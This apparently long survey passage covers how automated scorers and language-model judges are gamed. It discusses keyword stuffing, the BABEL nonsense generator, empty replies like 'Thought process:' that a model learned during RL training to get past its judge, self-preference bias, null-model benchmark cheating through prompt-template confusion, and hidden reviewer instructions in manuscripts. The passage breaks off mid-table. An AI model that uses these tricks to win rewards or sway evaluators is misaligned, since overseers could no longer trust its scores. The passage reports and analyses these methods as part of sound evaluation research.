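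Short-answer questions should be easier to game with single words, because their scoring engines check for particular content. In *Managing What We Can Measure*, Higgins and Heilman (2014) tested the three open-source engines that had performed best in a public competition. They altered real answers by making them longer, adding words from the question, or adding general academic words. Cahill and colleagues report that some of these simple changes had large effects, that the effects differed greatly between engines, and that nobody could have predicted the differences from the engines' designs alone.

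An ETS patent, Higgins, Bejar and colleagues (2019), in *Systems and methods for evaluating susceptibility of automated scoring engines*, describes a test of this kind in more detail. The program added zero, one or two extra copies of an answer, up to 30 words from the prompt, and up to 30 academic words, in every combination. It then computed the average gain from the most effective combination:

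$$\Gamma = \max_{s}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\text{Score}(s(R_i)) - \text{Score}(R_i)\right]$$

Here *R* is a student's answer, *N* is the number of answers, and *s* is one combination of changes. If 200 answers average 1.2 points before the changes and 1.9 after the best combination, Γ is 0.7.

The researchers tested three engines on ten prompts. On four of the prompts, the best of more than 50 combinations raised one engine's average score by more than a point. Adding two copies raised this engine's scores by only 0.18 points on average, so extra copies can't have been the main cause. A student with a single attempt wouldn't know which combination to use. But adding words from the prompt raised scores to some extent on all three engines, and copying those words takes no knowledge of the subject.

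One remedy is to train graders on gamed answers. *Enhancing Security and Strengthening Defenses in Automated Short-Answer Grading Systems* (2025) reports that this made short-answer graders significantly less susceptible to gaming, especially when the researchers combined several graders by majority vote or regression. GPT-4 also showed promise at recognizing gamed answers.

### Keyword lists at an online school

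In 2020 a twelve-year-old in Los Angeles worked out a similar trick without any training data. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* recounts that the boy, Lazare Simmons, got 50 percent on his first history assignment on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. His mother told him that some teachers grade more harshly than others, but when he explained that the grade had arrived less than a second after he submitted his answers, she realized that an algorithm was grading him.

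They began adding keywords to the student's answers. *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (Slashdot, 2020), quoting The Verge, reports that for one question he added "Wealth, caravan, ship, India, China, Middle East". Lists like this were apparently enough for a perfect grade on any short-answer question. He usually took the words from the article or video that the question was based on, so he had to look at the material but didn't have to connect the ideas in it.

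Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* quotes The Verge's report that two other students, at different high schools, often just pasted the question into the answer box, assuming it would contain the keywords. One had done this all semester and received full credit "pretty much every time." The same strategy raised scores on all three engines in the ETS test.

The evidence is a few students' accounts, and Edgenuity didn't respond to The Verge's requests for comment. More than 20,000 schools used the platform, but there is no count of how many answers passed this way. The accounts do agree with each other, and they fit the explanation in Schneier on Security's *Hacking AI-Graded Tests* (2020) that the program searched for keywords without analyzing their meaning. Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*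 adds that short answers were only a small part of the assigned work, which limits how much the trick could raise a student's overall grade.

### Replies with no answer in them

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident that some language-model judges accept replies containing no answer, even when the judge has a reference answer to compare them with (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*). Such a judge ought to be much harder to fool. It can recognize a correct answer in different words, and a list of keywords that doesn't answer the question shouldn't match the reference.

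Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, to answer questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, acted as the judge, comparing each answer with a reference answer and outputting YES or NO. Training made the kinds of answer that got a YES more frequent. During one run, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 other questions. Its entire reply was "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of cases and "Let's solve this problem step by step." in another 3 percent. The judge accepted about 90 percent of these replies.

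Zhao and colleagues then tried ten such replies on a range of judges. The replies were a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and the word "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each reply to every question in five sets, about 18,000 questions ranging from grade-school arithmetic to general science. Since none of the replies contains an answer, every acceptance is false. The table shows false acceptance rates in percent. The middle columns are averages over the ten replies, and the last column is the highest rate for any one reply on any one set.

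| Judge | All five sets | Grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K) | Competition math (AIME) | Highest single rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 83.4 | 89.1 | 95.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 79.1 | 82.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 87.6 | 54.0 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 21.5 | 3.6 | 53.6 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3 | 8.5 | 3.7 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 4.7 | 28.2 | 57.7 |
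| General-Verifier | 9.7 | 9.4 | 14.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.5 |
| Master-RM-7B (retrained) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 |

The last column matters more for gaming than the averages do, because someone who wants a high score will use whichever reply works best. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, rejected most of the replies almost every time, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87 percent of the competition problems.

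Here too, high agreement with human graders made the flaw hard to see. On 500 answers from a model that was trying to solve the problems, agreement was 0.88 for Qwen2.5-72B and 0.90 for GPT-4o.

Blocking the ten replies wouldn't solve the problem, because there are many others like them. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar in meaning to three of the English replies, and tried six of the results on GPT-4o. The model accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the arithmetic questions.

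### How a judge can overlook an empty reply

The judge's instructions are to compare the final answer in the reply with the reference, and to output NO if the reply is unclear or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models that are also given the question sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own answer with the reference. If the reference is 432 and the judge also gets 432, it would output YES even if the reply contained only a colon. An ordinary wrong answer, such as 216, visibly conflicts with the reference, which may be why the same judge does well on normal answers.

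The researchers noticed Claude 4 sometimes doing this. They tested the idea on two Qwen models by removing the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. Qwen2.5-72B's false acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on the arithmetic questions and from 54.0 percent to zero on the competition problems.

A second experiment, which they ran for a different reason, also fits this explanation. They asked four judges to reason step by step before giving a verdict, and took the majority of five verdicts. Qwen2.5-7B's false acceptance rate on the arithmetic questions rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. Llama 3 8B's rate stayed near 78 percent on arithmetic but dropped from 82 to about 8 percent on the competition problems. Self-solving would produce this pattern, because a small model that reasons step by step can solve the easy problems and so approves the empty reply, but it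 can't solve the hard ones and finds no match.

But self-solving can't be the whole explanation. Without step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 8B accepted most of the empty replies to competition problems, few of which it could have solved. Removing the question also had much less effect on a set of open-ended questions with longer reference answers, where the rate at which Qwen2.5-72B accepted empty replies fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, even though it could no longer see the questions. The judge may have read the reference, which comes straight after the reply in the prompt, as a continuation of the reply, so that "Solution" followed by the correct answer looked like a complete solution.

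Larger judges aren't consistently harder to fool either. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) had the lowest false acceptance rate, but it hardly agreed with human graders (0.10). The rate was high for the next two sizes, low for the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and high again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the smallest model only looks for differences between the two texts, and that only the largest models tend to solve the problem themselves.

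### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues fixed the flaw by training a judge on examples of it. They started with 160,000 answers already labelled YES or NO. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. Typically, this sentence only states the task, as in "we need to find the mode, median, and average". They made sure that none of the ten test replies was among these sentences, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set.

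The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1 percent of the empty replies on average. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, so it had not become robust by rejecting everything.

The 20,000 new examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on only the original 160,000 answers, averaged 1.1 percent, compared with 12.6 percent for the untrained model. The extra examples mostly improved the worst case, which fell from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. The labels on the original 160,000 answers came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had approved "Thought Process:" in the failed run, yet its verdicts on ordinary answers were good enough to train a much more robust judge.

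The repair covers the openings of solutions. Zhao and colleagues note that phrases at the end, such as a model's claim to have checked its work, might also mislead a judge, and they leave this to later research.

### Judges from 2026

Newer judges reject "Thought process:" much more reliably than older ones. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested several judges with 14 worthless replies on 471 math problems. Of the two judges from 2026, Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5 percent of the problems and "True" on 0.4 percent, and rejected the other 12 replies every time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2 percent. With the same prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted it on 86 percent.

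But Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also accepted a single opening brace, "{", on 84.7 percent of the problems. A test with only the phrases from the 2025 study would have missed this. Both 2026 judges are open models of moderate size, so these results don't show how the largest commercial models behave.

Lyu and colleagues left the question out of the prompt for these judgments, as Zhao and colleagues had recommended for math. When Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B without the question, it accepted "Thought process:" on only 12 percent of a set of high-school math problems, compared with 86 percent in Lyu and colleagues' test. The problems differed, but probably not enough to explain the gap, so the wording of the rest of the prompt must matter a great deal. Leaving out the question therefore does not reliably prevent false acceptances, and a false acceptance rate applies only to a particular combination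 of model and prompt.

A model in training can learn to exploit a flaw in the judge only if it sometimes produces the phrase that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues define a phrase's exposure as how often the model produces it, multiplied by how often the judge accepts it and by the number of replies in a training step. If a model gives 256 replies per step and 4 percent of them are just "{", Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the judge would reward about nine of those replies per step. If 4 percent were "Thought process:" instead, it would reward about one every three steps.

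Their starting model almost never produced such phrases (only 19 of its 174,760 replies fell into any of the 14 categories), so the researchers planted the phrases in its earlier training data. In the main experiment, a phrase took hold in 12 runs. The first to do so was always the phrase with the highest exposure, but in six of those runs it was not the one that the judge accepted most often. This may be why the model in the 2025 study settled on "Thought Process:" when its judge would have accepted many other empty replies, since a model that has learned to explain its reasoning will often begin that way.

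### Counting words and changing the task

Keywords worked at Edgenuity because the program counted them. Memorized passages may work on e-rater for a similar reason, since it counts features the passages supply, such as correct grammar and orderly paragraphs. With this kind of scorer, the choice and number of words matter. For example, "caravan" earns credit on a question about trade routes but presumably none on one about photosynthesis. A developer can remove that advantage by changing what the program counts.

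The reply "Thought process:" contains nothing for a judge to count, and with several judges a blank space worked nearly as well. If Zhao and colleagues are right about self-solving, the reply gives the judge nothing to compare, so the judge checks its own answer instead. That would explain why the same few words work on thousands of unrelated questions. Adding more of them shouldn't help, but changing the judge's instructions can make a large difference.

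Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received only a reference answer and a brace, and it marked them as a match more than four times out of five. This case fits neither description, because the brace has no content to count and the judge, without the question, had no problem to solve.

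## Text generated to please a scorer

Defenders of essay-scoring engines used to argue that expert writers could fool the engines but students could not. Perelman recounts in *BABEL Generator* that he decided to test this claim with another computer, which he considered less intelligent than any student. In 2014 he and three undergraduates from MIT and Harvard wrote the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, in four weekly meetings. A user enters one to three keywords, and the program outputs about 500 words of meaningless text that looks like English prose.

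According to Cahill and colleagues, nobody has described in detail how BABEL works, but it builds on the Dada Engine, which produces random text from a grammar. Such a grammar consists of sentence frames with gaps and lists of words or phrases that can fill each gap. The program randomly chooses a frame and the words or phrases to fill its gaps. The frames are easy to spot in the output. An essay about a national curriculum contains the sentence "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." In an essay about a theater, the same frame produced "Humankind will always encompass money; some for probes and others with the taunt."

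Perelman says the team based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater's features. They tested the essays on the four engines they could access: e-rater, LightSide, a classroom version of Vantage's IntelliMetric, and EASE, which MIT developed for the online course provider edX. All four gave the nonsense essays high scores. The team did not test Pearson's engine because the company had refused Perelman access in 2012.

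The most detailed results are for e-rater, which the team reached by paying for practice tests on a GRE website. Some of the other engines had a 500-word limit, but this site accepted up to 1,000 words. To make longer essays, Perelman generated two from the same keywords and randomly interleaved their paragraphs. He obtained 38 scores, 19 for each of the GRE's two essay tasks. Sixteen essays received a 6, the highest score, and none received less than a 4. Sorting them by the word counts on Perelman's website shows how much length mattered:

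| Length in words | Essays | Scored 6 | Scored 5 | Scored 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481–536 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 558–946 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 955–998 | 21 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

The same generator wrote all of these essays, so the long ones made no more sense than the short ones, but doubling the length raised the score by one or two points. Another essay, of 1,071 words, got a zero and a warning that it was too long to score accurately. Feedback on top-scoring essays included a line from the GRE scoring guide about articulating "a clear and insightful position on the issue".

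### ETS's detector and the dispute over it

Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They took 100 prompts from a graduate admissions test, a test for future teachers and a test of English proficiency, chose keywords for each prompt by hand, and generated at least 1,000 BABEL essays per prompt. They report a total of 106,239 essays, but the numbers in their table add up to 109,211. The 2014 version of e-rater scored most of the essays 4 or 5 and didn't flag any of them. The 2016 version, which had new features for coherence and grammaticality, gave more 3s on three of the five tasks. On a task that asks students to compare two sources, the scores didn't change.

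ETS had therefore confirmed Perelman's finding, and Cahill and colleagues also offer an explanation for it. They compared BABEL essays with student essays on each of e-rater's features, using a statistic that is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and 1 when they don't overlap. The statistic for vocabulary was 1.00 on all five tasks, so the BABEL essays used rarer words than almost any student did. A teacher would find that suspicious, but e-rater's weighted sum gives credit for it, no matter how far the value is outside the range of real essays.

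The features that earned BABEL essays high scores also made them easy to detect. Cahill and colleagues trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each case, to distinguish BABEL essays from student essays by their e-rater features. They chose student essays with similar e-rater scores, so the score alone couldn't separate the two groups. The classifier made no mistakes on 41,260 essays held out of the training data.

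The BABEL essays in the test came from the same generator as those in the training data, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. For an exam, the rate at which the classifier flags real students matters more. Cahill and colleagues ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests. Their abstract reports 76 flags, all on essays that human raters had scored 1 or marked as unscorable. Their table adds up to 90, because the abstract's figure covers only the source-comparison task. One of the 90 essays had a human score of 2. By either count, the classifier flagged about two essays in 10,000, and nearly all of them were very poor.

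The one flagged essay they reprint, about an invasive flatworm, has "perusing" and "characteristic predators" where one would expect "reading" and "natural predators". It reads as if someone had swapped synonyms into a model text and then misspelled many of them. If so, the detector caught a real attempt at a similar trick, but one essay is little evidence of how common such attempts are.

Perelman replied in 2020 that the detector solves a problem that doesn't exist, because no student could run BABEL during an exam. He had built BABEL to show that e-rater gives credit to meaningless text, and e-rater still did. The detector flags a BABEL essay, but the scoring equation gives it about the same score as before. Perelman thinks the detector would almost certainly miss a student who had memorized rare words and learned to pad sentences.

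ETS's main defense is that human readers see these essays. On the GRE, a second person already scores an essay when e-rater and the first human rater differ widely, and according to Cahill and colleagues, the new flag would also bring in a second person. On a practice site with no human raters, the flag could result in a score of zero.

Comparing e-rater's score with a human rater's works well against pure nonsense but less well against mild padding. In the earlier GRE procedure, e-rater only checked the human score. According to the 2020 ETS website text that Perelman quotes, the final score is now the average of the two if they closely agree. A BABEL essay would fail that comparison. But suppose a human rater gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it a 4.5 because of a few dozen memorized words. If that counts as close agreement, the final score rises by a quarter of a point without further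 review.

Neither paper tests whether students can do this. Perelman's generator used far more rare words than anyone could memorize, while ETS's earlier experiment with synonyms changed at most one word in 20. Cahill and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether essays with only a fraction of BABEL's nonsense would fool e-rater as well.

They also tried a more general measure, which comes closer to what Perelman was complaining about. It represents each content word in an essay as a list of 300 numbers, a vector, derived from the contexts in which the word appears in news text. Related words have similar vectors. The measure is the average similarity of all pairs of words:

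$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

Here *n* is the number of content words, and the cosine of two vectors is larger when the words are more closely related. BABEL essays averaged between 0.092 and 0.096 on the five tasks, and student essays between 0.103 and 0.135. The two groups barely overlapped on four tasks but overlapped considerably on the source-comparison task, where e-rater also gave BABEL its highest scores. Even on tasks where it separates the groups, *C* measures only how closely an essay's words are related, so scrambling the words of a good essay would leave it unchanged.

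### Essays written by language models

A language model can write an essay that stays on topic and makes sense, so checks for off-topic or nonsensical writing would not catch it. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 200 essays each in response to two GRE prompts, with a target length of about 500 words. Professional GRE raters scored the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that some of them came from AI, and e-rater scored the same essays. E-rater's average score was higher than the human raters' for all ten models. The table shows seven of them; for the other three, e-rater's average was 0.66 to 0.69 points higher.

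| Model | Human raters | E-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.42 | 5.00 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Vicuna | 3.88 | 4.55 | 0.67 |
| Llama 13B (2023) | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater still ranked the ten models in almost the same order as the human raters, with only Gemini and GPT-4o swapped. So it would work reasonably well for comparing these models, but not for deciding whether an essay deserves a 5. In the worst case, the original Llama, human raters gave 78 percent of the essays a 2 or lower, which the GRE scoring guide describes as seriously flawed or worse, while e-rater gave 78.5 percent of them a 4 or higher.

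Length doesn't seem to be the reason, because the human essays were longer overall. E-rater's values for organization and development imply that a typical essay by a human test taker had about 8 elements of 73 words, and a typical GPT-4o essay about 12 elements of 44 words. The AI essays had fewer errors in usage and mechanics, more elements, and usually longer words.

The likelier reason, according to *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026), is that AI produces polished language but not necessarily the strong reasoning that often accompanies it in human writing. Hao, a research director at ETS, says the findings don't suggest that e-rater is flawed, only that generative AI has changed the assumptions behind it. But the score is informative about reasoning only under those assumptions, so this distinction doesn't help a teacher who relies on the score.

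A student who submits one of these essays benefits from e-rater's overrating, which is 0.65 points for GPT-4o, and also gets credit for the 4.67 points that human raters thought the text deserved. Better scoring cannot remove this second gain. Hao considers this mainly a problem for unsupervised assignments, since test centers can keep AI tools out.

Detection helps to some extent. Zhong and colleagues trained a classifier on e-rater's features, and it distinguished GPT-4o's essays from human ones with 98.8 percent accuracy. However, its training data included other GPT-4o essays on the same two prompts, and nobody had edited the AI text. The researchers expect accuracy to fall when people revise the AI essays or mix them with their own writing.

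Whether a scoring program rates generated essays above or below human ones also depends on how the program works. In *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of program on human essays, then used them to score 15,437 human essays and 3,023 essays by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Scorers built on pretrained language models such as BERT and RoBERTa rated the GPT essays 10 to 15 percent higher on average than the human ones. Older neural networks and programs with hand-picked features rated the human essays considerably higher.

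E-rater also uses hand-picked features, but the two studies don't contradict each other, because they make different comparisons. Zhong and colleagues compared e-rater's scores with human ratings of the same AI essays. Bevilacqua and colleagues compared the scores that the same scorer gave to AI and human essays. They didn't use human ratings of the AI essays as a standard, so the GPT essays may really have been 10 to 15 percent better. Their study does show that scorers trained for the same task can rank the two kinds of essay differently, and that the scorers most accurate on human writing also rated GPT essays most favorably.

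Polished language also affects current chatbots. The University of Cambridge (2026) reports a test in which three leading AI systems, including the versions of Claude and ChatGPT available in April 2026, graded more than 750 psychology essays by students at three UK universities. The systems matched the examiners' broad grade bands 35 to 65 percent of the time. They undervalued the best essays, overvalued the worst, and were all "oversensitive to linguistic features".

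### Self-preference

Bevilacqua and colleagues suggest that their BERT-type scorers may have favored GPT's writing because it was familiar, since the scorers and GPT had learned from some of the same text. Researchers have looked for a similar effect in language-model judges, called self-preference, which is a judge's tendency to favor its own answers, or those of related models, more than their quality justifies.

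The last part of that definition makes it hard to measure. If a judge picks its own answer 70 percent of the time, it may be biased, or it may simply write better answers than its competitor. For questions with known correct answers, one can separate the two cases. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, break the bias down as follows:

$$\text{Bias} = (1 - A)\,I - A\,(1 - L)$$

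*A* is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better. *L* is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is better, and *I* is the same probability when it is worse. Suppose *A* is 0.6, *L* is 0.9 and *I* is 0.4. The judge gives itself 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in undeserved votes and misses 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 in deserved ones, so the bias is 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. It votes for itself in 70 percent of comparisons, but its answer is better in only 60 percent.

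Earlier studies treated a high *I* as evidence of self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues point out that *I* is calculated from questions the judge got wrong. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right. If it guesses, it will pick its own wrong answer about half the time, even without favoring itself.

Their control is to replace the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question, and ask the judge again. Anything left after subtracting the second probability from the first is due to whose answer it was. Here are the results for six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, on instructions from AlpacaEval:

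| Judge (billions of parameters) | Votes for its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over another model's inferior answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest model looks the most biased without the control, but its 49.8 percent was probably guessing. Once the control is applied, the small models show no self-preference, and the excess grows with size from 7 billion parameters up. The largest model rarely votes for a bad answer, but when it does, the answer is disproportionately its own.

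In reproductions of four earlier studies, about half of the results remained statistically significant. The paper also gives a figure of 89.6 percent, but its abstract and introduction use it for different quantities. Asking judges to reason step by step before voting did little to reduce the bias.

AlpacaEval's instructions have no correct answers, so the majority verdict of three other language models determined which answer was inferior. If a large Qwen model both judges and writes by somewhat different standards from those three, it will look biased even if it never favors an answer for being its own. On a reading test with known answers, the excess was negative for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, but Llama 4 Scout still favored its own wrong answers by 6.5 points, so different standards don't explain all of the effect.

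*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) avoids the problem of unequal quality in another way, by comparing a judge's answers with answers rated equally good by separate benchmark judges. It also counts a judge as biased if it underrates its own answers. Scoring the answers cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 or more for human annotators, but the measurement depends on the benchmark judges' scores.

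### Judges and their relatives

A judge may also favor models from the same developer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this with four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers.

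The obvious test is whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen's answers more than it supports the others. It did, by 16 points, while the Yi judge showed no such preference. But Qwen wrote the best answers on the panel and Yi the worst, and this measure followed the models' strength almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.95). Awuni and colleagues therefore keep the answers fixed and change the judge:

$$\text{FPS}_f = P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f)$$

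A judge's average support for a model family's answers is 1 if it always prefers them. Qwen's answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Yi's answers received 0.497 from the Yi judge and 0.421 from the others, the same difference. The Yi judge's preference for its own family had been hidden because Yi's answers were weak. The differences for Gemma and Llama were 8.4 and 3.4 points.

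The researchers also had people compare some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. If the model judges had favored their own family's answers because those answers were better, accounting for the human verdicts should have shrunk the effect. It stayed about the same (0.370 without the human verdicts and 0.382 with them, on a log-odds scale). This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items and may have missed small differences in quality.

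Familiarity statistically accounts for much of a judge's preference for answers from its own model family. Awuni and colleagues computed the probability that the judge would have assigned to each token of an answer. The typical probability was about twice as high for answers from the judge's own family. Adding this measure to the analysis reduced the family effect by 61 percent. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, because high-probability wording may have other features in common.

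The average preference of 6.7 points is small next to the effects of BABEL, but it matters on a leaderboard where scores are close. In the AlpacaEval top ten that Awuni and colleagues used for comparison, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points. A developer could benefit without improving its model's answers, by choosing a judge from its own family or by training its model on text from the judge's family. All four families date from 2024, and the study doesn't show whether newer commercial judges have preferences of the same size.

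### One reply to every question

Self-preference gives some models a modest advantage, even if nobody planned it. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025), Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how high a score someone could get by deliberately gaming the evaluator. They built "null models", programs that ignore the question and always return the same text. A human judge would never prefer such a reply to a real answer, so the correct win rate is zero.

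They began with replies that ChatGPT had written to sound persuasive, for example by claiming to meet every criterion for a high rating. The AlpacaEval 2.0 judge, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, gave these replies win rates of less than 1 percent.

Another reply worked much better because it exploited the layout of the judge's prompt. A benchmark program pastes the question and the answers into a template, which the judge receives as one continuous text. Zheng and colleagues wrote a reply that confused the judge about which parts of this text were the template and which were the answer. They then improved the reply with an automated search that made small random changes and kept those the judge responded to best. The search used a public collection of instructions and none of the benchmarks' own questions.

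| Benchmark | Constant reply | After automated search | Best verified real model, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate (%) | 76.8 | 86.5 | 57.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate (%) | 59.5 | 76.9 | 51.3 |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate (%) | 67.2 | 83.0 | 82.6 |
| MT-Bench, score from 1 to 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

AlpacaEval's length correction made the problem worse. The constant reply was short, and the correction adjusted for that by raising its win rate 17 points before the search and almost 10 after it.

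A language-model judge reads its instructions and the work it is judging in the same stream of text, so the work can affect how the judge understands its task. E-rater doesn't have this weakness. BABEL could supply the features that e-rater measures, but an essay can't change which features e-rater measures. With a language-model judge, gaming is harder to distinguish from tampering. The null model didn't alter any of the benchmark's files, but its output stopped the judge from making the comparison that the benchmark's designers had asked for.

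Without the automated search, the reply won only 2.9 percent of comparisons when Llama 3 8B was the judge and 0.4 percent with Llama 3 70B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that these models were harder to mislead with instructions than GPT-4 because they follow instructions less well. Once the search could query the Llama judges directly, the win rates rose to about 95 percent for both.

Two defenses fell short. One was to keep the real form secret and publish only reworded versions. A reply that the researchers found by searching on reworded forms still won 92.1 percent of comparisons on the original, with Llama 3 8B as the judge. The other was to reject replies whose wording a language model finds too improbable. With the limit set so that it never rejected GPT-4 Turbo's genuine answers, the reply that had won 76.8 percent passed.

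Anyone who read the null model's output would notice something was wrong. But Zheng and colleagues also attached their text to real answers from GPT-3.5, which raised the win rate above 90 percent with the Llama judges, and they warn that someone could use a language model to make the manipulation harder to notice. They demonstrate the method but don't report that anyone had used it on a public leaderboard.

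The judges in these tests were models from 2023 and 2024. Later work has found weaknesses in newer ones, including Claude 4 Sonnet and o1, which accepted near-empty replies in tests by Zhao and colleagues. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested a range of attacks and defenses and found that judges could still be manipulated, whether they scored one answer or compared two. Their resistance depended heavily on the model and the wording of the prompt. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found no combination of model and settings that was reliable throughout, and reports that paraphrasing or small formatting changes could still affect verdicts. These studies tested different manipulations, so they don't show whether the null model's reply would fool a judge from 2026. A benchmark's developers could easily check by submitting a few constant replies before publishing any scores.

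### Instructions hidden in manuscripts

In 2025 reporters found that some researchers had hidden instructions in their manuscripts, for example in white type on a white page. The instructions told any AI system reading the paper to review it favorably. Someone reading the paper wouldn't see them, but a reviewer who pasted the file into a chatbot would include them.

In the null-model experiments, GPT-4 Turbo almost never chose the replies that merely asked for a good rating, which gives some reason to doubt that a plain request hidden in a paper would work. But those replies contained no answer and had to beat a real one. A hidden request in a competent paper only has to turn a borderline review into a positive one, which the experiments didn't test.

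## What repeated attempts do to a score

Someone who is allowed to try again can raise a score by making several attempts and keeping the best one. Best-of-N selection does this all at once: a system produces N candidates, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. With resubmission, the party sees each score before making the next attempt and may learn from it. To see what either practice rewards, write the score of attempt *i* as a sum:

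$$S_i = Q_i + B_i + E_i$$

*Q* is the quality of the work on the evaluator's scale. *B* is exploitable bias, the credit an evaluator gives for features that don't make the work better, such as padding. *E* is random error, which would change if the evaluator scored the same work again. Keeping the attempt with the highest total favors higher values of all three.

### Luck

Suppose a student keeps submitting the same essay to a language-model judge whose scores vary by a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The essay's quality and the judge's bias stay constant, so the best score differs from the average only by luck. After N submissions, the best score is expected to exceed the average by 0.5 times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

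| Attempts | Expected maximum (standard deviations) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The first ten attempts bring more than half the gain that a hundred would. For large N, the highest score grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this standard result to analyze this kind of selection. An engine such as e-rater always gives the same text the same score, so resubmitting an unchanged essay gains nothing.

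Now suppose the student writes a new essay each time, and quality, bias and error all vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.87, and the best of ten essays scores 1.33 points above average. How much of that is quality follows from an identity in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[Q] + (s-\mathbb{E}[S])\,\frac{\text{Var}(Q)}{\text{Var}(Q)+\text{Var}(B)+\text{Var}(E)}$$

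Quality makes up a third of the variance in scores, so it accounts for a third of the gain, about 0.44 points. The highest-scoring essay is better than average, but by much less than its score suggests. In this model, extra attempts never make the selected work worse, but that result depends on assuming that the components of the score are independent and normally distributed.

### Passing by persistence

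Someone who can retry a test with a pass mark needs only one lucky attempt to pass. Suppose an evaluator accepts every right answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. Someone who is never right passes at least one of N independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.95^N. Someone who is right 20 percent of the time passes a single attempt with probability 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24.

| Attempts allowed | Never right: probability of passing | Right 20% of the time: probability of passing |
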